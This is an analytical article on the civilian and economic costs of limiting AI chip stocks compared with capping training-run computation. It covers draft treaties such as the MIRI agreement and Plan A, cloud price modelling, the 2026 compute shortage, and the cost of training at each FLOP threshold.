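# The civilian and economic costs of limiting AI chips compared with capping AI training runs

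## What chip stock limits and training caps restrict

Modern AI systems such as ChatGPT depend on specialised chips that a handful of companies design and even fewer can manufacture. Most proposals for governments to slow the development of the most advanced systems therefore limit either the chips or the computation done on them. A chip stock limit restricts how many AI chips companies or countries may produce, own or install, regardless of what the chips are used for. A training cap restricts how much computation may go into making any single AI model, however many chips exist.

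A chip stock limit restricts computing capacity, while a training cap restricts one use of that capacity. This distinction accounts for most of the difference in their costs. The two limits overlap in practice, because inspectors must locate chips before they can check how they are used. No international agreement contains either limit yet, so the details come from draft treaties and policy scenarios.

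### Chips, models and units

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for AI work. The most common type is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), which evolved from the chips that draw images in video games. Nvidia is the main supplier of these GPUs, and Google designs its own type of AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit). Both types do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, and these operations make up nearly all of an AI model's arithmetic.

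A model consists largely of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. It usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from very large datasets, and continues with post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Inference is the computation that runs each time somebody uses the finished model. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a limit on chips cannot restrict training alone.

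Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures how fast a chip or group of chips works. The usual reference point for speed is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on numbers stored in 16 bits. An H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity, whichever chips supply it.

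Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimates here assume that an H100 works at half its rated speed, or about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats that level as realistic but optimistic. At that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) takes about 560,000 H100-hours, which is 64 years for one H100 or a little over three weeks for a thousand. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 56 million H100-hours, a hundred times as much, so a company with 100,000 H100s would also need a little over three weeks.

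These times depend on the number format, because chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Some developers accept the loss of precision. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would need about four years.

### How many AI chips there are, and who owns them

The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that bases its estimates on vendors' earnings reports, industry analysts and press coverage. Its January 2026 *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the capacity of the leading AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation. Part of the gap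 between chips sold and chips in operation arises because weeks or months can pass between delivery and first use.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts total worldwide sales of AI chips up to the end of 2025 at 20.2 million, but the figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips is different. The two measures can grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. That is about a tenth of the 20.2 million total.

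The stock is growing so fast that any figure for it is soon out of date. The world total tripled during 2025. In late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold per quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months.

Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* ("hyperscalers" are the largest data-centre operators). Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. All these figures count chips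 by owner rather than location, and US companies often build data centres in other countries.

The remaining quarter or so belongs to a group that, according to Epoch AI, includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, firms that buy chips for their own use, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. The government-backed projects made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of these projects.

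Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the largest scale yet reached, largely rent their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Together with xAI, they probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, under a quarter of the capacity in operation. That figure excludes Google's and Meta's own AI laboratories. The hyperscalers also rent chips to many other customers and run their own products on their chips, including search features and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI calls the division of capacity between these uses quite unclear, so any estimate of what a ceiling on chips would displace is incomplete.

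Frontier developers' share of the world's AI computing power may also rise. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total, and Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could hold a much larger share within a few years. If so, a limit on chips would restrict frontier developers more than it would have in 2025.

### Ways to limit the hardware

A production cap restricts how many new chips factories may make in a year. It is probably the easiest hardware limit to police, because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten count just three producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips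 need.

A production cap works slowly. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year must have added about 13 million. If governments froze output at that level and each chip lasted four years, the stock would still climb to about 53 million before levelling off. So a cap at current output is in effect a limit on growth, and how much it constrains buyers depends on how fast their demand would otherwise have grown.

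A ceiling on installed stock covers existing chips as well as new ones, so a company at its ceiling would have to retire old chips before installing more. This gives governments direct control over the total, but it requires a register of every existing chip above some size. If regulators counted physical chips, buyers would move to the most powerful models, and the pattern in the Broadcom figures would spread across the industry. That is a good reason to count H100-equivalents instead. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their draft relies mainly on the combined computing capacity of a cluster (a group of connected chips).

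Some proposals limit the speed of a cluster. A ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s corresponds to about 10,000 H100s at full speed, and 10^20 to about 100,000. Such a ceiling restricts how quickly anyone can accumulate operations in one run. If both ran at half their rated speed, a cluster at the lower ceiling would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the higher ceiling would need under eight months. The ceiling does not limit total computing power worldwide, because an owner could in principle run many separate clusters.

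### Ways to limit the training run

A training cap forbids any single run that would use more than a set number of FLOP. Inference and smaller runs stay legal.

Some arithmetic shows how different this is from limiting capacity. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 supply about 140 billion H100-hours in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 56 million of them, or 0.04 per cent. Put the other way round, about 6,400 H100s working for a year are enough for such a run. A chip stock limit could make the run impossible only by holding every potential developer below that number of chips, which would mean breaking up every large data centre. A looser ceiling makes computing power scarcer and dearer, and it leaves the owners and renters of chips to decide which uses to give up. (The 0.04 per cent understates what developers need in total, because they also spend computation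 on experiments and on runs that fail.)

A training cap can be fixed or adjustable. Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a developer who stays just under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could, after three years, train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to about a ninth of its original level within two years, which would bring smaller and smaller companies and laboratories under a rule that began with the largest.

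A low training cap is also harder to enforce than a high one. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. For a high cap, that means large data centres, and satellites can mostly find a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents from its cooling equipment if nobody tries to hide it. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Enforcing a low training cap therefore requires a fairly complete register of chips, even if the aim is not to reduce their number. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of open data, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

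### What the published proposals contain

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four set numerical limits on computation, and the other four deal with verification without specifying what the limit should be.

| Limit | Proposals with it | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on training runs above a set size | 4 | 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP |
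| Lower ban for post-training | 1 | 10^23 FLOP |
| Licence or monitoring for training runs above a set size | 3 | 10^22, 10^25 and 10^25 FLOP |
| Ban above a set processing speed | 2 | 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Licence or monitoring above a set processing speed | 3 | 16 H100-equivalents, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Cap on chip production | 2 | no figure in the comparison |

The strict training caps differ by a factor of a thousand. By the conversion above, the lowest allows three weeks of training on 1,000 H100s and the highest allows three weeks on a million, so the cost of a training cap depends on where it is set.

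Of the four proposals, the two with the lowest training caps also have production caps, and the two that allow runs up to 10^27 FLOP also have speed ceilings. None relies on hardware limits alone. Considering a chip stock limit or a training cap by itself helps separate their costs, but proposed agreements tend to combine hardware limits with training caps.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, is the most detailed of these texts and has the lowest training cap. Published in November 2025, it is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and a technical body would run inspections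 and propose changes to the thresholds.

The draft sets rules for training runs according to how much computation they use. Anyone may carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site. Above 10^24, the draft bans training, although the technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The thresholds are adjustable, and in an emergency the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need the Executive Council's approval.

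A cap of 10^24 FLOP is below what developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded the cap as of mid-2025. Those models could stay in service, partly because many are free to download and no government could recall them. Their owners could still modify them, but only with post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. The draft would therefore stop the next generation of large models and prevent anyone from repeating much of what the industry did in 2025.

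The chip rules are meant to support the training rules. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Governments would have 120 days to arrange this. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. The threshold of 16 is a compromise that covers every supercomputer but spares nearly all home devices, and a cluster small enough to remain undeclared would need years to reach the banned level of training.

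New chips would be tracked from the factory to the data centre, and a factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making them. The draft would also let the Executive Council limit the chip stock itself by capping total annual production, so that no country can build up spare capacity and then leave the agreement. The cap should leave room to replace ageing chips, with "modest expansion for approved applications". That would severely restrict a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, but the draft does not require the Council to impose a cap.

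Scher and colleagues seriously consider removing existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. With the chips still in place, it could start much sooner. Scher and colleagues nevertheless decide against removal because people have legitimate reasons to run existing AI services, and a ban on new chips would forfeit the value of the applications those chips could have served. They think monitoring can work, so they judge that the extra warning time is not clearly worth that loss. Their argument is qualitative, but they accept very large sacrifices elsewhere in the same text, including limits on research, so their decision is some evidence that the civilian cost of removing chips is high.

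The argument also assumes that running existing models is safe. Scher and colleagues base this assumption on the models of August 2025, which did not seem able to do much to advance AI research by themselves. They write that once models can do that, controls would have to cover inference as well as training, and monitoring could become much harder or even impossible.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but several clauses could turn this cap into a limit on hardware and so affect ordinary computing. If inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing, the operators must switch them off. The technical body may restrict how fast chips run or how quickly they exchange data, because training with 2025 methods needs far faster connections between chips than inference does. The draft also restricts research into faster and more efficient AI chips, so better hardware would no longer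 make inference cheaper. These restrictions would add to the burden of monitoring.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a plan in 2026 that treats hardware quite differently. *AI 2040* presents this plan, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its story, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the core of the plan as an arms-control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI development together so that neither has to fear the other will race ahead.

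Under the plan's general chip rule, participating countries limit growth in their total production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold a year, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the website LessWrong. They also confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, with transparency and monitoring requirements similar to those for data centres. In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032.

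These ceilings are high by present standards. Fourfold growth is faster than the 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, so the rule would not restrict today's market and would cost chip buyers roughly nothing. Five billion H100-equivalents is 250 times the amount sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and a stock that grew 2.5-fold a year from that point would reach that size around the end of 2031. The cap starts to restrict production in the scenario because AI has set off an industrial boom. The optional production cap in the MIRI draft is stricter, with room for replacements and a little more, and under current conditions it would cut off most of the growth chip buyers expect.

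*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A's caps exclude home electronics unless their production heads towards about twice current levels. Producers of capped goods need tradable permits. By 2032 in the scenario, demand for robots and computing power is so high that permits are the main constraint on supply and cost on the order of $200,000 per robot. According to the LessWrong commentary, even that figure is too low given the plan's other assumptions, and the robot cap would slow economic growth significantly.

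## How a ceiling on chips raises the cost of cloud AI

Most people who use AI do not own AI chips. They use a service such as ChatGPT, or their employer pays a cloud provider for each request its software sends, and the provider runs the model on chips in a data centre. A ceiling on the chip stock affects these users through the price and availability of those services.

A strict ceiling stops the stock of AI chips from growing while people keep finding new uses for AI. Cloud customers bid up the rental price of chips, or providers keep their prices the same and ration access. Some customers drop uses that are no longer worth the price or switch to a smaller model. Chip owners collect the higher price although their own costs have not changed, and this extra income is called scarcity rent.

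### How fast demand would outgrow a fixed stock

Providers measure inference in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, Nvidia's newest, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could write about 20 billion tokens a second with short requests and about 500 million with very long ones.

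For a fixed model and request length, Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, through more chips and faster ones. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year. The demand figure is uncertain because it rests on counts of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together, which mix small models with large ones, and because prices changed over the same period. Even so, the gap is wide enough that Epoch AI expects a shortage without any ceiling. A strict ceiling measured in H100-equivalents would remove most of the growth in capacity, and providers would have to meet new demand by getting more out of the chips they had.

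### A model of one year under a ceiling

Let Q be the amount of AI service that buyers use in a year, p its price, and A the amount they would use at a price of 1. A simple demand curve connects them:

Q = A·p^(−e)

The exponent e is the price elasticity of demand. If e is 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in price cuts use by about 1.5 per cent. When a ceiling fixes the amount of service available, the price has to move until buyers want exactly that amount:

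p = (A/Q)^(1/e)

Suppose p, Q and A all start at 1. Over the next year, demand at a constant price triples, so A becomes 3. Better software doubles the service each chip delivers, so a fixed stock of chips supplies Q = 2. With e = 1.5, the price is (3/2)^(1/1.5), or about 1.31. Buyers get twice as much service as the year before and pay 31 per cent more for each unit.

Without the ceiling, companies could have bought more chips at the old cost. Each chip would have delivered twice as much, so the price per unit would have halved to 0.5, and buyers would have used 3 × 0.5^(−1.5), or about 8.5 units.

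Buyers lose the area beside the demand curve between the two prices, which is the integral of 3·p^(−1.5) from 0.5 to 1.31, or about 3.2 times the first year's total spending. Half of this is rent, because buyers pay chip owners 0.81 more for each of the 2 units they still get, a total of 1.62. The other 1.62 is deadweight loss, the value above cost of the 6.5 units that nobody gets to use. These losses would not be visible in spending figures, because buyers spend 2.6 under the ceiling and would have spent 4.2 without it.

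The gap also compounds. After three such years, the price would be 2.25 with the ceiling and 0.125 without it, an eighteenfold difference.

The weakest assumption is that companies could buy any number of chips at the old cost. Supplying 8.5 units would take 4.2 times as many chips within a year, but the real stock only tripled in 2025. If factories can at most triple the stock, the price without the ceiling falls to 0.63 instead of 0.5. The ceiling then costs buyers 2.3 times the first year's spending. Chip owners gain 0.8 times that spending, about half as much as before, because they would have collected some scarcity rent anyway. The remaining 1.5 is deadweight loss. The ceiling therefore costs buyers less when chips are already scarce than in the simple example, but the loss is still large.

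The model also assumes that the price of AI service consists entirely of computing costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion, so computing took about 60 per cent of what customers paid. If a company in that position passed on exactly its extra costs, a 31 per cent rise in the price of computing would raise its prices by about 19 per cent.

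### How strongly buyers respond to price

The closest measurements of e come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-source model there at different prices, so the researchers could compare sellers of an identical product. Their two main estimates are 1.08 and 1.11.

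Those figures overstate the market's short-run elasticity, as Demirer and colleagues point out, because they include customers who switch to a cheaper seller. A ceiling on chips raises costs for every seller, so switching would help customers little. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper sellers automatically, which may account for some of the measured response. Lisk (2026), in a student thesis on the same marketplace, finds that users switch much more readily among open-source models, or among proprietary ones, than between the two groups. That is also evidence about switching, and it doesn't show how much total use would fall if all prices rose.

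Over several years the elasticity could be higher than 1.1, because firms need time to decide whether to build AI into their work. Demirer and colleagues note that large price declines from one year to the next may raise use far more than a brief change does. An elasticity of 1.5 is a guess about the longer run. The table repeats the example with other values. In every row the price without the ceiling is 0.5, and the losses are multiples of the first year's spending.

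| e | Price under the ceiling | Buyers' loss | Rent to chip owners | Deadweight loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.76 | 3.50 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 3.30 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 2.0 | 1.22 | 3.55 | 1.45 | 2.10 |

Buyers lose about the same amount at any elasticity of demand between 1 and 2, but the elasticity considerably affects how much of that loss goes to chip owners. At an elasticity of 0.5, which is plausible for the first months of a ceiling, the price more than doubles and nearly three-quarters of the loss is a transfer to chip owners. If buyers respond more strongly over time, more of the loss comes from uses that never happen.

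### What the shortage of 2026 looked like

No government has imposed such a ceiling, but for much of 2026 buyers wanted more AI chips than factories could make. That shortage only partly resembles a ceiling, because supply kept growing quickly and customers could expect new chips within months. Customers could not count on that growth under a binding ceiling.

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, collects the big cloud companies' own statements about the shortage. Microsoft told investors in January that "customer demand continues to exceed our supply". Amazon expected customers to claim almost all its supply of one new chip by the middle of the year, and Google reported that even its eight-year-old chips were fully in use. In October, NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying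 Off* still described a shortage of computing power that had held back Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, for years. Azure's sales nevertheless grew 48 per cent that quarter, which could hardly have happened if the stock of chips had been fixed.

Rental prices rose too, though not for every chip. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) gives prices for one-year contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants. The investor Tunguz tracks Nvidia's newer B200 chip through a commercial price index, and *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compares the prices that 75 providers advertise.

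| Price per chip-hour | Start | End | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200, median on demand | $3.20, end of 2024 | $4.00, end of 2025 | IFP |
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, short-term | $2.31, early March 2026 | $4.95, April 2026 | Tunguz |
| Chips from 2024 or later, median advertised | $2.12, October 2024 | $5.45, November 2026 | Sarı |
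| Chips from 2020 to 2023, median advertised | $1.35, October 2024 | $1.60, November 2026 | Sarı |
| Older chips, median advertised | $1.77, October 2024 | $1.06, November 2026 | Sarı |

The price levels in the table are not comparable with each other, because contract prices and advertised prices cover different customers. Sarı's medians also shift when providers add chips to their lists or drop them. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the market, since it sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent. But Epoch AI also reports that prices per chip-hour had risen about 30 per cent by May 2026. The rise in H100 contract prices is the most informative figure, because the chip was more than three years old and most people in the market had expected its price to fall as better chips arrived.

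During the shortage, many customers were refused service before they were charged more. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips seldom change their prices, so they run out when chips are short. When its staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had nothing left. Sellers of proprietary models also seldom change prices, and did so in under 2 per cent of weekly observations in data from Demirer and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic dealt with excess demand by cutting customers' quotas at peak hours.

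Rationing of this kind makes the model's result optimistic, because the result depends on the remaining service going to whoever values it most, and a quota or a waiting list doesn't ensure that. A ceiling would raise prices first for smaller customers, who mostly depend on shorter contracts. The largest AI developers rent tens of thousands of chips at a time for four or five years. They would keep their old prices until their contracts ended, and until then they would hold much of the scarcity rent that chip owners could otherwise have charged.

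### Which uses drop out, and who collects the rent

In an early example of a use of chips losing out, OpenAI shelved its video generator Sora partly to free computing power for other products, according to Ojha in *The Compute Crunch*, a newsletter on the AI business. A company can choose between its own products by comparing what each earns from the same chips.

Across the wider market, the uses most at risk are those for which buyers will pay least per unit of computing, and this can differ from their value to society. For example, Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers in late 2025 paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, which makes web pages rank higher in search results, but $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. A low price per token doesn't necessarily mean a use would disappear. Translation often runs on small models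 that need little computing, so it could survive a steep rise in the price of computing.

The form of the ceiling determines who earns the extra profit from scarcity. A limit on installed chips benefits their current owners, and five US companies own most of the stock. A limit on production also lets chip makers charge more for each new chip. Some TSMC customers were already offering double the normal price for manufacturing capacity, according to IFP. SemiAnalysis expects chip owners to earn higher margins on equipment they have already paid for and to keep old chips in service longer.

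Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. If the full $15 billion paid for only the first data centre, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-hour. The actual price must be lower because the deal includes part of the second, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

When supply is fixed, selling more chips to one customer also leaves fewer for others. IFP estimated the effect of Nvidia making more H200s for China. The H200 uses the same type of memory as the newer and faster B200, and memory makers had no spare capacity. Every 100,000 H200s could therefore delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have about 1.7 times the computing power of those H200s. The estimate assumes that the supply of this memory cannot grow at all, so it is closer to an upper limit than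 a forecast. The trade-off still matters for the design of a production cap, because if a cap led factories to make the wrong mix of chips, users would lose more computing power than the stated size of the cap implied.

### Whether falling costs make a fixed stock harmless

One objection is that AI gets cheaper so quickly that a fixed stock of chips could serve more people every year. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on six tests of AI ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of GPT-4-class models fell about 1,000-fold over two years, or roughly 32-fold a year.

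If service per chip rose 32-fold in a year while demand tripled, the model's price would fall by almost 80 per cent even under a ceiling, but there are good reasons to expect a much smaller fall.

Part of the fall in prices comes from faster chips, but these would count for more towards a ceiling measured in H100-equivalents. Another part comes from competition. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-source models cost 87 per cent less than proprietary ones of similar measured ability, so sellers' margins and reputations evidently account for a good deal of the price. Lower margins would reduce prices without freeing any chips. The remaining ways to get more service under the ceiling are better software, smaller models and a loophole in the measure. H100-equivalents count only the speed of arithmetic, but the speed of memory usually matters more when generating text one token at a time.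 Buyers could therefore replace old chips with ones that have faster memory and get more service without breaching the ceiling.

Speculative decoding is a software technique in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, close to the doubling in the worked example. But most large providers probably use it already, so another doubling would have to come from something new.

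Customers have also moved to better models as AI has become cheaper, so the average price they paid per token on OpenRouter barely changed in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. Tasks have grown as well. An ordinary request contains about 8,000 tokens of input, while a coding agent (a program that plans and carries out a job in many steps) may send 128,000. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips generate one-fortieth as many tokens at the longer length. The cost per task can therefore rise while the price per token falls, if the task is now to repair a large program instead of answering a question.

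The objection also depends on what counts as harm. In the example with e = 1.5, suppose service per chip triples instead of doubling. It then keeps pace with demand, and the price stays at 1. Yet the buyers' loss rises from 3.2 to 4.4 times the first year's spending, because each chip the ceiling keeps from them could have done more. If service per chip quadruples, the price falls 17 per cent and the loss reaches 5.4. When demand is less responsive, with e = 1, efficiency gains don't change the loss, and when e is below 1 they shrink it.

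A fixed stock of chips could be very costly even if nobody paid more than today. For prices to stay level, service per chip has to grow as fast as demand would at constant prices. If demand grows tenfold a year and service per chip only doubles, the price nearly triples in the first year.

A ceiling on chips would affect some uses of cloud AI more than others. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. Demirer and colleagues found that most customers already use models well below the best available. Routine questions, summaries and translations could probably continue with little change, but coding agents and other long tasks that need the largest models would become scarce.

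### Who depends on the chips

OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI. NDTV Profit reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had about 30 million paying users in mid-2026. Software engineers, who number about 30 million worldwide, are among the heaviest users. In a 2025 survey cited by Epoch AI, 47 per cent of developers used AI every day, or about 14 million people if the survey is representative. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly use up to $300 worth of tokens a day.

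Firms' spending on access to AI models for use in their own software rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, according to an industry estimate that Demirer and colleagues quote. They also found that about half of the firms buying models through Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent the bulk of their work to a single model. Such firms could find it awkward to switch if their provider ran short of chips. *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Azure took in $33.2 billion and Google's cloud business $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that revenue is unrelated to AI, so it is an upper limit on the size of the exposed market.

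The benefit to these users is harder to estimate than their number. SemiAnalysis claims, partly from its own heavy use, that AI tools can return 5 to 10 times what they cost. On the model's demand curve, total value is e/(e − 1) times spending, where e is the elasticity, so returns of that size correspond to an elasticity between about 1.25 and 1.11. At 1.5, total value is only three times spending. If the claim held for buyers in general, the short-run estimates from OpenRouter would be more accurate than 1.5, and more of the buyers' loss would be rent. But SemiAnalysis is an enthusiastic customer that also sells research on the AI boom, so its claim is weak evidence about the average buyer. Spending also excludes people who use free versions. Their losses would be additional, and a provider short of chips has an obvious reason to cut free access first.

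Only part of the world's AI computing power serves these users. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that the five largest frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation. They divide this between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing for inference, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research that it spread over several years, according to reports that Epoch AI collected. By 2025 it split its computing power about evenly between inference and R&D. Anthropic devoted a slightly larger share to R&D that year. Epoch AI put its training costs at $4.1 billion, compared with $2.7 billion for inference. IFP cites an expectation that inference will account for up to two-thirds of AI computing across the whole market in 2026.

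### How a training cap could free chips for inference

A training cap could instead lower prices for cloud customers, because chips that developers may no longer use for very large training runs can be used to answer queries.

A cap on training runs would affect fewer chips than the R&D share suggests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, find that most R&D computing goes to other work, such as small experiments, generating training data and developing models that are never released. Their new evidence comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, two developers that had recently gone public. Much of this other work would stay legal under a high cap.

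If all five frontier developers split their computing power as OpenAI did in 2025, they had about 3 million H100-equivalents in R&D, and final training runs used fewer than half of them. A cap that stopped every final run would therefore free at most roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the stock in operation. Moving all of them to inference would add about 12 per cent to the capacity outside R&D and, with e = 1.5, lower prices by about 7 per cent. This one-time fall is small compared with the 31 per cent increase in the worked example.

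Developers may well keep some of the freed chips for themselves. They can run more experiments below the cap, or make up for less training with more computation on each answer (inference), for instance by letting a model work longer on a problem. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that a developer who can freely trade training against inference should spend similar amounts on each. A cap on training would shift computation towards inference and raise the computing power needed for the hardest questions. And if developers expected to earn less from models they could no longer improve as quickly, they would order fewer new chips, which would offset part of the increase in supply for everyone else.

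## What a cap on training runs costs developers and their customers

A training cap would first affect companies planning a run above it, and the number of such companies depends on where the cap is set. In mid-2025, no published model was estimated to have used more than 10^27 FLOP in training, so a cap at that level would not have stopped anyone at the time. By contrast, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP. A cap that low would also require inspectors in data centres whose owners have never trained a large model.

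### Who trains above each level

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 560,000 H100-hours. That costs $1.3 million at $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price that SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, and $3.4 million at $5.97, Amazon's list price in the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* gives a wider range of about $2 to $12 an hour for chips rented on demand, but a developer who needs thousands of chips for weeks is unlikely to pay the top rate.

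| Cap in FLOP | Chip rental for one run at the cap | Models above it, mid-2025 | Forecast of models above it, end of 2026 | H100s that could reach it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | $1.3–3.4 million | 50–100 | no forecast | 64 |
| 10^25 | $13–34 million | at least 33 | 77 | 640 |
| 10^26 | $130–340 million | at least 2 | 24 | 6,400 |
| 10^27 | $1.3–3.4 billion | none known | 2 | 64,000 |

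The rental figures are for 16-bit arithmetic (8-bit would roughly halve them), and they leave out staff, data and failed attempts. Newer chips also offer more performance per dollar, which has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Even so, the lower figures are consistent with the little that developers have disclosed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $48 million at $2.35 an hour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

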